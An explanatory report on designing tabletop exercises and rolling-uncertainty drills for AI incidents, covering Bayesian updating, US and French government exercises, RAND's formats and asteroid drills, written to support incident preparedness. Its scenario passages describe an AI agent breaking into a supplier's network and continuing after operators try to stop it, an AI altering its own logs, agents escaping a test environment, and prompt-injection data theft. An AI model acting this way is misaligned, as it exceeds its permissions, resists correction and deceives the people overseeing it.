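# Tabletop exercises for rehearsing responses to AI incidents under uncertainty

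## Tabletop exercises, AI incidents and changing probabilities

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people talk through their decisions in a staged crisis, without operating any real systems. Participants are usually the people who would have to act in a real crisis, such as executives, officials and engineers. Someone presents a scenario, the participants explain what they would do, and observers note where the plans or the people fell short. Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now hold such exercises for AI incidents. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting, according to Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026).

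A rolling-uncertainty drill is a tabletop exercise in which information and probabilities change over successive updates, so the players have to revise their judgement of the cause while they are still deciding how to respond. It is designed for AI incidents, where responders may not know what happened for days and each new piece of evidence may suggest a different cause. In an ordinary tabletop exercise, such as one on a data centre fire, the players know what has happened and debate what to do.

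### How a tabletop exercise runs

US exercise doctrine divides exercises roughly by whether participants carry out actions or only discuss them. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the federal guide to running exercises, classes tabletop exercises and games as discussion-based and drills as operations-based, meaning that people react in real time. A drill covers one function in one organisation, such as an evacuation, and its supervisors measure the result against an established standard. An AI company could drill its on-call engineer by timing her as she actually cuts off an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools). In a tabletop exercise on the same subject, she would only say that she would cut it off. A lawyer might then ask which customers would lose service, and the two might find that neither knows who may give the order.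 A rolling-uncertainty drill belongs with tabletop exercises despite its name, because nobody in it touches a live system.

War games are older, and the Australian Army's *Army Wargaming Handbook* traces them to Kriegsspiel, which so impressed the chief of the Prussian general staff in 1824 that he recommended it to the whole army. NATO's wargaming handbook lists three elements: players who make decisions, friction from the mechanics of the game, and feedback. Rules or a live opponent determine what each move achieves, so a player can make a sensible choice and still end up worse off. Simple tabletop exercises lack this kind of resistance.

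*Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes basic tabletop exercises from more advanced ones. In a basic exercise, the scenario stays constant while the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced form, pre-scripted messages change the scenario step by step, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. A drill in which players revise their probabilities as an incident unfolds needs the advanced form, because a constant scenario would give them nothing to revise.

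The players discuss the crisis and make decisions. The facilitator leads their discussion and controls the release of new information. In CISA's *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2024), a template from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the facilitator also answers questions about the situation, while evaluators record the discussion and help to write it up. The designers decide the cause and course of the incident beforehand. This is the hidden truth of the exercise, which the players do not know. US doctrine has a similar document, the "ground truth", used to keep the details of a scenario consistent.

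An inject is a piece of new information that the players receive at a planned moment, such as a log file, a call from a journalist or a message from a supplier. In Homeland Security doctrine, the word applies only to operations-based exercises, but *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) defines a "message inject" more broadly, as any pre-scripted message that participants get during an exercise. Injects arrive within turns. A turn is one round of briefing, discussion and decision, after which scenario time moves forward, perhaps by an hour or a week. Turns let a tabletop exercise, which typically lasts between two and eight hours, cover a longer crisis.

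Grance and colleagues also warn against long scenarios, because participants then spend their time dissecting the story and neglect the exercise's objectives. This advice suits an exercise that checks whether people know their roles, but it needs some adjustment when the objective is to judge evidence, because dissecting the material is then part of the task. A reasonable compromise is to keep the background short and put the detail into the injects.

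Immediately after play ends, the staff and players hold a short debrief called a hotwash. A written after-action report records what happened, the gaps found and the changes recommended. Under the Homeland Security doctrine, evaluators compare what the players did with what current plans and procedures required, look for the root cause of any difference, and propose corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. This method works well when a good plan exists. If the plan doesn't cover the situation, evaluators can report the gap but have no standard for judging how the players handled it.

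### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the event is an AI hazard. Experts at the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, took more than 18 months to agree on the definition of an incident.

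That definition sorts events by their effects. Responders also need to sort them by cause, and three categories are useful for this.

- **Misuse:** a person turns a working AI system to a harmful end. A criminal might use a coding assistant to write the software that locks a hospital's files.
- **Accident:** nobody intends harm, but the system fails or people rely on it wrongly. In one of the In-Q-Tel scenarios a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos, at a moment when a video with grave geopolitical consequences depends on the tool's verdict.
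- **Loss of control:** people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. An agent with orders to test its owner's network might break into a supplier's network as well, and carry on there after its operators have tried to stop it.

Brennen divides incidents more simply into intentional ones, such as the poisoning of training data, and unintentional ones, such as user error. Loss of control of an AI system does not fit neatly into either category. There may be no human attacker, yet the system could leave traces in the logs much like an attacker's. If it can react to the responders, containing it may be more like fighting an intruder than fixing a fault. One incident can also belong to both categories, as when an employee carelessly gives an agent the permissions it then uses to do damage.

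### Why ordinary response plans fit poorly

A typical response plan for a cyber incident is to find the intruder, isolate the affected machines, fix the vulnerability and then restore from a clean backup. In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that existing response models do not suit the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They grant that some AI incidents do fit. For example, organisations have established practices for handling leaks of personal data, and these also apply when the leak happens through a chatbot.

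Four other types fall largely outside the existing frameworks, in their view: model theft, attacks on a model's integrity, inputs crafted to make a model misbehave, and misalignment incidents, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Responders lack a clear way to detect these incidents, attribute them (judge who or what caused them) or put them right. Theft is the simplest example. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, leaves the owner's copy intact, so there is nothing to restore from backup, and fixing the vulnerability does not recover the stolen copy.

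The available measures are different too, and different organisations control them. A hospital that uses an AI system can switch off the affected application, but only the system's provider can freeze further training, revoke access for all customers or return to an earlier version of the model that it knows to be safe. After an attack on the model's integrity, responders may be unsure which version is safe. Gekker and colleagues therefore want plans for each role in the supply chain, with explicit authority to take disruptive action. They propose tabletop exercises on AI-specific scenarios to expose the gaps in existing plans.

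This diagnosis rests on expert judgement rather than on tests of response plans. Fourteen workshop participants scored the priorities, further experts rated how hard each would be to carry out, and individual specialists then wrote the analyses. Response frameworks came third for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, though independent reviewers in RAND's quality-assurance process took that conflict into account when they checked the recommendations. The specific mismatches do not depend on the ranking, however, and are easy to verify by reasoning through a case like the stolen model.

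Brennen adds that AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so she recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. The plan should cover what to do with the system while responders look for the cause. She also wants response policies to give guidance on when to keep watching a suspect system and when to intervene. This choice is hard because shutting a system down may stop the harm but also cut off the evidence needed to explain the failure. Responders therefore have to act on probabilities and adjust their response as those probabilities change.

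### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

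Suppose a company's chatbot starts giving strange answers. The security team thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with the model and a 90% chance of an ordinary software fault. An engineer then notices that the strange answers appear only when a message contains a particular phrase. Suppose this pattern would appear in 90% of tampering cases and 10% of ordinary faults. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 9, so the team should now consider tampering and a fault equally likely.

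Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such chatbots, 10 have a tampered model and 90 have a fault. The pattern appears in 9 of the 10 with a tampered model and 9 of the 90 with a fault, so half of the 18 chatbots that show it have a tampered model.

In this example, a clue that fits tampering nine times better than it fits a fault makes tampering only an even bet, because tampering was rare to begin with. People who hear the ratio may well conclude that tampering is nearly certain. Had the prior been 1%, the same clue would have raised the probability only to about 8%. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, so a second clue with a ratio of 9 would take the team from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But the second ratio has to take account of the first clue. If another engineer reads the same log and reports the same pattern, the team has learned almost nothing new and should hardly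 change its estimate.

### What makes the rule hard to apply

Applying this arithmetic in an exercise about an AI incident raises three difficulties. The first is that it may be unclear when the incident begins, partly because definitions differ. If an agent has escaped its permitted environment but has not yet harmed anybody, the OECD would call that only a hazard, whereas Brennen counts potential harm and would already call it an incident. The early signs may also look like routine errors, and a team cannot revise the probability of an explanation that nobody has thought of. In the odds form, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, because any likelihood ratio multiplied by zero is zero. A team whose checklist omits loss of control can therefore collect a great deal of evidence for it without judging it any more likely.

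Someone may also be manipulating the evidence. The likelihood ratio of 9 in the chatbot example assumed that tampering usually leaves a visible pattern, but an attacker who knows what the engineers look for will try to hide it. If only 10% of tampered models then show the pattern, the same share as among ordinary faults, the ratio falls to 1 and the pattern no longer helps distinguish tampering from a fault. Because the same log entries can support different conclusions depending on how they were produced, players have to assess that process too. An AI system outside its operators' control could pose the same problem if it could alter its own logs.

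Finally, there is no agreed model for the probabilities. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. The remaining 5% is an unreliable prior for a deliberate attack, because the incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies gave AI agents wide access to their systems, and the count omits attacks that went unnoticed or that companies kept quiet. The likelihoods are even less certain. If the chatbot's designers believed that 30% of ordinary faults produce the telltale pattern, rather than 10%, the ratio would drop from 9 to 3 and the posterior from 50% to 25%. Nobody has data that would settle which figure is right. The people who write the exercise have to choose one, and a player who arrives at 25% when the writers expected 50% may have reasoned correctly from a different but equally defensible assumption.

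## Choosing the purpose, the players and the format

The people who write an exercise should decide what it is for before they set any probabilities, because only some purposes require a correct answer. An exercise can train people, test a plan or explore a problem that nobody has a plan for yet. The same incident can serve all three purposes, for example an AI company noticing at two in the morning that one of its agents is sending files to an unfamiliar server.

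### What each purpose requires

If the company wants to train people, the players are the engineers and managers who might be on duty during an incident. The scenario needs a definite cause, and the designers need a view of what a sensible person would conclude from each inject. Otherwise nobody can tell an engineer whether she overreacted to the first log file. The training has worked if she judges the next case better, and the organisers have to give her another case to find out. Her opinion that the session was useful is much weaker evidence.

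A plan test examines the company's written procedures. The players should be the people named in the plan, because using a stand-in won't show whether the real head of security knows she is allowed to disconnect the agent. The scenario should test the parts of the plan that look weak, for instance by making the head of security unreachable on a long flight. An exercise that finds a fault has succeeded. If everything goes smoothly, the plan may be good or the scenario may have been too easy.

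An exercise can test whether an organisation responds quickly enough. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to attack US government bodies faster and in greater numbers. It urged organisations to exercise their response plans regularly and to designate staff with the authority to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. In the same article, a vice president at Elastic, which sells security software, cited his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. A plan that requires a committee to meet before anyone revokes a password would be too slow to stop such an attack, and an exercise could show this in a single turn.

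An exploratory exercise suits problems that no plan covers. For example, the company may never have considered what it would tell the government if the agent turned out to be acting on its own. There may be no correct answer, so scoring the players makes little sense. The designers could also leave the cause open. It helps to invite outsiders, because a lawyer, an official and an engineer from a rival company would each notice different problems. The organisers want a list of hard decisions, missing capabilities and disagreements. They should repeat the exercise with other groups, since one run reveals only what one group happened to think of.

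These purposes interfere with each other when a team pursues them all in one afternoon. An engineer who knows that her manager is scoring her has a reason to keep quiet about a step in the plan that she doesn't understand. If the plan is still a rough draft, a poor response could be the fault of either the plan or the player. It is usually better to explore first, then write a plan and test it, roughly as CISA did in 2024.

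### CISA's two exercises in 2024

In June 2024 CISA held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from agencies including the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice, and from companies including Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that 15 companies and several international cyber defence agencies took part.

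The participants worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, in three modules similar to turns. CISA did not disclose the contents at the time, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). It later released the first scenario through its web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The JCDC is the part of CISA that works with industry.

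Two of the four objectives on that page concern information sharing, namely what companies and governments could usefully tell each other about an incident and what each needs in order to work together. The other two were to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and to find improvements to industry and government response plans. CyberScoop reports a more basic aim of working out what an AI-related cybersecurity incident is. An exercise in which participants are still discussing what counts as an incident is exploratory, even if some of them bring their own plans.

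Objectives like these call for injects that reach only some of the players. For example, a designer might tell only the cloud provider that a customer's AI system is leaking data. The facilitator would then ask the provider whom it would inform, how soon, and what its lawyers would make it leave out. The facilitator could then ask the FBI what it could do with such an incomplete report. The exchange would show where information stops being passed on, which no participant could have seen alone.

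The size of the group suited this purpose. With 50 people and four hours, each person could speak for less than five minutes, even if no time went to briefings. That is enough to find out who holds which information, but far too little to train anyone's judgement or to learn how any one player would revise a probability.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI models, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco later that year. More than 90 experts took part, including some from the financial sector. The purpose had moved from exploring a problem to testing a plan, a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. CISA changed the players to match, adding operators of critical infrastructure who were building AI into their own systems. A bank that uses an AI model may see the effects of an incident first, while the model's developer has the technical knowledge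 to explain them, so testing the playbook with developers alone would have left out the users' side of the exchange.

CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025. It covers how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what the agency may do with the reports. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, credited about 150 specialists from the two exercises with shaping it and promised regular updates.

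A published playbook is a more concrete result than most exercises produce. It is harder to judge whether the exercises improved it, because the praise comes from the agency and participating companies, and the announcement identifies no provision that changed as a result of the exercises. Publishing the draft alongside the final version would have helped. The playbook also mostly covers who passes information to whom, so responders who follow it still have to work out what caused the incident.

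### Government exercises since 2024

CISA's series page lists only those two exercises, but other bodies have since held their own. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, prepared one for the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. In its scenario, many companies use an open-source model to summarise emails and search documents. Researchers publish a vulnerability in the model, and opportunistic attackers exploit it through prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read). The attackers extract confidential data from several companies, including a fictitious financial firm called NovalTrade Capital. Facilitators receive this storyline in their briefing with an instruction not to give it to the players, who must piece the events together themselves.

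The US Army has used tabletop exercises for something closer to market research. In April 2026 it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for half a day, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an Army article on EIN Presswire. They considered a future Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary's AI attacks Army networks faster than people can respond, and the Army asked which existing products could help. An earlier Army exercise, in September 2025, gathered about 15 chief executives. The commander of Army Cyber Command left the 2026 session with 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product. That is a reasonable result for an exploratory exercise, but the Army learned little from it about how well its own defenders would cope.

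Members of two US House committees played a war game on AI-enabled cyberattacks in July 2026. They took the roles of US officials and advisers, according to a committee statement on EIN Presswire. Legislators do not run the response to a cyberattack, so such a game is mainly useful for informing their work on laws and budgets.

On 16 October 2026 the US agencies CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies recommend drills as part of preparing for these incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker tricked the agent through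 prompt injection, its actions count as instructed and the definition does not apply. A company could use an exercise to test what its staff do before they know whether the agent was tricked, and therefore which procedures to follow.

Further exercises may follow. NIST plans a standing group on AI incident management that could use tabletop exercises to identify gaps, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. CISA was also about to launch a new tabletop programme in October 2026, but it is not a direct successor to the AI series. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* describes its subject as the recovery of critical infrastructure from cyberattacks in general.

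### RAND's "Day After" format

RAND, a policy research organisation, used its "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems in 1995. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers ran a scenario of a crisis between Iran and the United States six times in five months, refining it between runs. RAND now applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

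*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation, spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players form a simulated Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. In the first of two turns, the players receive a briefing, work out what it means for the country and recommend a response. In the second, the crisis has advanced and they must decide again.

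Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that each scenario combines an urgent crisis with a sign of where AI may be heading. In Two Moonshots, China announces that it will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, while a US company claims to have built it already and asks the government for immediate support. The players must decide how to respond to a claim they cannot check. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, says the need for credible technical verification was a recurring theme across six runs.

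In the final step of some "Day After" exercises, the players return to the present and discuss what the government should have done earlier. Players who have just discovered that nobody could verify the company's claim are well placed to propose a team that could, because people see the value of a capability more easily after needing it. This step also turns the discussion of an imaginary crisis into proposals for real preparation.

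Most of the design choices make the exercise easy to attend and to repeat. RAND describes the games as portable and time-efficient in *"Day After" AGI Games*. A senior official is more likely to spare two hours than two days, and she can accept an invitation at short notice if there is nothing to read beforehand. The lack of preparation also prevents her staff from writing her position for her. The group is about the size of a real crisis meeting, and everyone has time to speak. Because the scenario is set only 12 to 18 months ahead, players can assume that today's laws, agencies and companies still exist while accepting an AI system more capable than any they know. However, the scenario goes out of date quickly.

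The result is an unusually large number of runs. Over about a year, Girven's team ran 52 two-hour sessions drawn from nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 players per session. RAND now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Repetition lets researchers distinguish a concern that arises in every group from one person's favourite idea, at least when the scenario stays the same. Changing the scenario between runs, as RAND did in 1995, improves it but makes the groups harder to compare.

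The short format is poorly suited to studying how players' probability estimates change. It has only two turns, so players form a judgement and revise it once. An observer cannot tell from one revision whether a player habitually overreacts to new evidence or found that one inject convincing. There is also no time to examine technical evidence, and because all the players respond as one group, nobody plays an opponent who adapts to their decisions.

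RAND uses a longer format when it needs a detailed assessment. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes an exercise with a preparation session and then a main event of one or two days. The 12 to 24 participants compare different ways of organising a military command and rate the risks of each. The preparation is worthwhile in this case because people cannot rate an organisational structure they have only just heard of.

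A "Day After" exercise produces a set of proposals. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, and playbooks for using them. Such proposals are what informed people thought of in two hours, and somebody still has to check whether they would work. Girven is similarly modest about the exercises, describing their goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

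### An hour for a small team

Australia's National AI Centre has an even shorter format for businesses. In *Test your scenario* (2026), a facilitator leads a team through a fictional problem in 60 minutes. The team spends 10 minutes on an introduction, 10 on a first discussion, 30 on timed injects and the last 10 agreeing on actions. The Centre recommends three to five participants, including the facilitator, who does not have to be senior or know much about AI.

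The three scenarios are about everyday uses of AI. A customer chatbot gives misleading information, a recruitment tool raises concerns about discrimination, and a grant application written with AI contains inaccurate citations. Participants read the Centre's guidance on good AI practice in advance but first see the scenario on the day. When someone says the company would check its policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. These simple questions quickly expose a policy that nobody has written down. At the end, the team chooses up to three priority problems and one to three actions it could realistically make progress on within a few months.

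Both this format and RAND's are short and require little preparation from players. The main difference is that the Australian players discuss their own organisation, so they can answer from experience and have the authority to fix the problems they find, whereas a group playing the US cabinet can only make recommendations. The Centre also asks facilitators to use the injects as written and not to change the core of the scenario, which helps inexperienced facilitators.

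The Centre combines training with plan testing because it wants teams to apply its guidance and see how they would respond in practice. It can combine the two because it rules out assessment. Facilitators are to create a no-blame atmosphere and tell participants that the session is about learning, so an employee can admit that she doesn't know who is responsible for the chatbot.

The format would need changes before it could train people to weigh evidence. Facilitators are supposed to steer discussion away from how the AI works, which is sensible for a meeting about accountability, but a team that wants to know whether someone has tampered with its chatbot has to discuss how it works. Half an hour for injects is also short. With three injects, players would have ten minutes each time to understand the new evidence, revise their estimates and decide what to do.

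### Exercises inside AI companies

Much less is public about AI companies' own exercises. In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Ya Libnan reposted the Axios article as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). The statement does not cover who takes part, how often the exercises happen, or whether they have changed any plans. Anthropic declined to comment, but its safety policy in 2025 provided for incident readiness exercises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of the non-profit's review of AI companies.

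Axios also reported that executives at several AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The possible causes included a group of AI agents escaping from an internal test environment and a criminal misusing a public model. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the resulting laws. An exercise with that focus might prepare executives for a hearing without helping engineers contain an agent. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* repeat these claims but add almost no evidence, because both rely on Axios.

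Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full after-action report could show attackers where the defences are weak. But outsiders currently cannot tell whether these exercises train responders, test plans or rehearse a political message. A company could reveal an exercise's purpose, the players' roles and the number of faults it has fixed without helping an attacker. It could also release old scenarios once they are no longer sensitive, as CISA did.

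### Matching the format to the purpose

The table below draws on these formats, except for its second row, which is a suggestion for a rolling-uncertainty drill. Players need more turns to practise revising a judgement than any of the short formats allow. Five or six half-hour turns fit into four hours, with time for an introduction and a debrief. The group should be small enough for every player to explain her estimate in each turn.

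| Purpose | Players | Length | Turns | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a team in its responsibilities | 3 to 5 people from one organisation | 1 hour | A first discussion, then timed injects | Up to three priority problems and one to three actions |
| Train people to revise their judgement | 4 to 8 likely responders | Half a day | 5 or 6 | Each player's estimates, for comparison with the designers' own |
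| Test a plan | The people whom the plan names, from every organisation involved | Half a day | About 3 | A list of faults and a corrected plan |
| Explore an unknown problem | 10 to 16 people with different expertise | 2 hours, repeated with new groups | 2, sometimes with a final return to the present | Missing capabilities, hard decisions and disagreements |

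## What asteroid and volcano drills teach about changing probabilities

A drill with five or six turns needs a defensible probability for each turn, and there is no agreed model for calculating these for AI incidents. In asteroid exercises, astronomers calculate the impact probability given to players just as they would for a real asteroid, and anyone with the data can check why it changed. CNEOS, the Center for Near-Earth Object Studies at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists twelve of these scenarios since 2013. Seven were for the Planetary Defense Conference, an international meeting of specialists, and five were for US government exercises. Volcano drills use a rougher model, but unlike asteroid drills, they include an early period when nobody can tell whether a crisis has begun.

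### How astronomers compute the chance of an impact

The designers invent an asteroid, simulate the sky positions that telescopes would have measured, each with a margin of error, and fit an orbit to them. In the scenario for the 2025 conference, astronomers had about a hundred observations from less than two months of tracking by 1 August 2024, according to CNEOS. Many slightly different orbits fitted these observations. By April 2041, the date of the possible impact, the asteroid's possible positions would cover a region hundreds of times longer than the Earth's diameter but only about a hundred kilometres wide.

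CNEOS filled the region where the asteroid could be with thousands of randomly placed simulated asteroids and calculated where each would go. The ones that hit the Earth trace a "risk corridor" across its surface, and the real asteroid cannot land anywhere else. The impact probability is roughly the share of simulated asteroids that hit.

More observations shrink the region the asteroid might pass through. The impact probability rises as long as the Earth stays inside that region and drops to zero once the Earth falls outside it. For example, if 160 of 10,000 equally likely orbits hit the Earth, the probability is 1.6%. If new observations then rule out 9,000 of the misses, the 160 hits are among 1,000 remaining orbits, and the probability is 16%. The odds of an impact have risen by a factor of about 12, which is the likelihood ratio of the new observations. The next observations might rule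 out all 160 hits at once, so a false alarm often looks like a growing threat until shortly before it ends.

A rise can even be the most likely next step, but that is no reason to raise the estimate in advance. The possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to today's estimate. For example, a probability of 1% might have a 70% chance of climbing to about 1.4% and a 30% chance of dropping to zero, which averages about 1%. So even a player who rightly expects a rise would be wrong to act as if it had already happened.

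### The 2025 conference exercise

In the conference scenario, a telescope survey in Arizona discovered the fictional asteroid 2024 PDC25 on 5 June 2024. Within days, astronomers put the chance of an impact in 2041 at 1 in 10,000. The estimate reached 1% on 27 July and 1.6% on 1 August, the date of the players' first official notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25*. The notice was in the name of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of asteroid observers and modellers whose creation the United Nations recommended. The possible impact sites ran from the Barents Sea through Eastern Europe and Africa to the Cape of Good Hope, then across the South Atlantic to the Antarctic coast and the South Pacific.

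The notice also listed when new information would arrive. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until mid-December 2024 and would then lose it until August 2025. CNEOS expected the August observations to move the probability to nearly 100% or, more likely, to nearly zero. Players could therefore weigh the value of waiting against the time they would lose.

The second notice, IAWN's *Updated potential for impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25*, is dated 28 April 2028. A spacecraft had flown past the asteroid 16 days earlier, and its data put the probability of impact at 100%. The possible impact zone had shrunk to a strip 470 kilometres long across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so most of the countries in the original corridor were safe. The asteroid would hit in 13 years unless somebody deflected it. The estimated range for its diameter had narrowed from 50–280 metres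 to 140–160 metres. The damage models estimated that the impact would affect about 490,000 people on average.

The first of these notices prompts a discussion about whether to spend money on a remote possibility, and the second about how to prevent a disaster. They give players much less practice in revising a judgement, because the estimate jumps from 1.6% to certainty with nearly four years in between. The ending was also unusual, since more than 98 in 100 asteroids with a 1.6% chance of impact will miss. Designers have good reason to choose one that hits, because players need something to respond to, but a series of drills that always ended this way would teach regular players to treat every warning as real. Some drills should end in a false alarm, and designers can decide how many when they write the hidden truth.

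### Two days at 72%

A US exercise in April 2024 kept the probability fixed. About 95 people from bodies including NASA, FEMA, the State Department and the European Space Agency spent two days discussing a single moment in a fictional crisis, according to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5* (2024). Astronomers had discovered an asteroid six months earlier and calculated a 72% chance that it would hit the Earth on 12 July 2038. Telescopes could not observe it for the next seven months because it was too far away and too close to the Sun in the sky. Its diameter was probably between 100 and 320 metres but could be anywhere from 60 to 800. An impact might affect nobody or as many as 20 million people.

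Several injects simply reminded the players of these facts. The new material was mostly about what they could do. Experts explained that a spacecraft that flies past an asteroid typically takes three years to develop, and one that stays alongside it takes five. At the end of the first day, a small group condensed the discussion into three courses of action for senior leaders to consider the next morning:

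- wait for new telescope observations in November 2024;
- start work immediately on a flyby mission, at a cost of roughly $200 million to $400 million;
- start work on a spacecraft that would stay with the asteroid, for $800 million to $1 billion, and decide later whether to equip it to deflect the asteroid as well.

Most participants wanted better information as soon as possible. But senior US leaders predicted that Congress probably wouldn't fund a mission to gather it until the probability of impact reached 100%. Telescopes might eventually provide that certainty, but the best launch dates could have passed by then, so the 14-year warning that had seemed generous at the start of the exercise began to look short.

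The existing rules specify when governments should start to consider missions but give no adequate method for choosing one. NASA concluded that the criteria for acceptable risk were not clear enough, and that the discussion needed go/no-go dates, by which someone must commit to a mission or lose the option. Planners had been listing the available missions and working out how much risk would remain. A participant from US Space Command suggested first deciding how much risk to accept, then choosing missions to match. NASA also recommended giving approximate costs for each decision point. This would help a cautious official, because keeping a mission possible for another year may cost far less than the mission itself.

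Of the participants who completed feedback forms, 91% agreed or strongly agreed that they left feeling better prepared. This is weak evidence that they were better prepared, because nobody tested whether they would make better decisions. An average of 41 people completed each form, so if the closing form was typical, the 91% represents about 37 people, or two in five of those who attended. The record of changes since the previous exercise, in 2022, is more informative. That exercise identified 11 gaps, and by 2024 NASA had made progress on some of them. For example, more people could run the models of impact damage, although the lack of suitable radar remained a problem. Some of the progress, such as a new space telescope for finding asteroids, would probably have happened without the exercise.

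Because the probability stayed fixed, a large group could examine one difficult decision from several sides, and nobody had to revise an estimate of how likely the impact was.

### The thresholds and a real asteroid

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning if an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies, starts to plan missions if the chance is greater than 1%, the asteroid is larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. The planning thresholds are only guidance, so the group can decide to wait.

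A real asteroid, 2024 YR4, soon crossed both. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructed the response for NASA from interviews with 36 experts and about 900 emails. The early stages looked much like the conference scenario.

| | 2024 PDC25 (fictional) | 2024 YR4 (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 5 June 2024 | 27 December 2024 |
| First estimates | 0.01% | About 0.05% |
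| Estimate reaches 1% | 27 July 2024 | 27 January 2025 |
| First IAWN notice | 1 August 2024, at 1.6% | 29 January 2025, at 1.3% |
| Highest estimate | 100%, in April 2028 | 3.1%, on 18 February 2025 |
| Outcome | On course to hit Africa in 2041 | Below 1% on 20 February 2025, then close to zero |

The January notice was the first that IAWN had issued outside an exercise. Astronomers were not surprised that the estimate had risen. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of CNEOS had calculated a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1% as more observations came in. It peaked 53 days after discovery and fell below 1% two days later. Further observations showed that the asteroid posed no threat to Earth for the next century.

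Three centres calculated the probability independently. At the peak, CNEOS had 3.1%, the European Space Agency's centre 2.8% and NEODyS, an Italian group, 2.3%. The centres gave less weight to observatories that reported no margin of error and excluded those that used outdated star catalogues. Someone suggested that an image from 2018 also showed the asteroid, but the asteroid would have been much too faint for that telescope to detect. An exercise that supplies only clean data gives participants no practice in deciding which data to trust.

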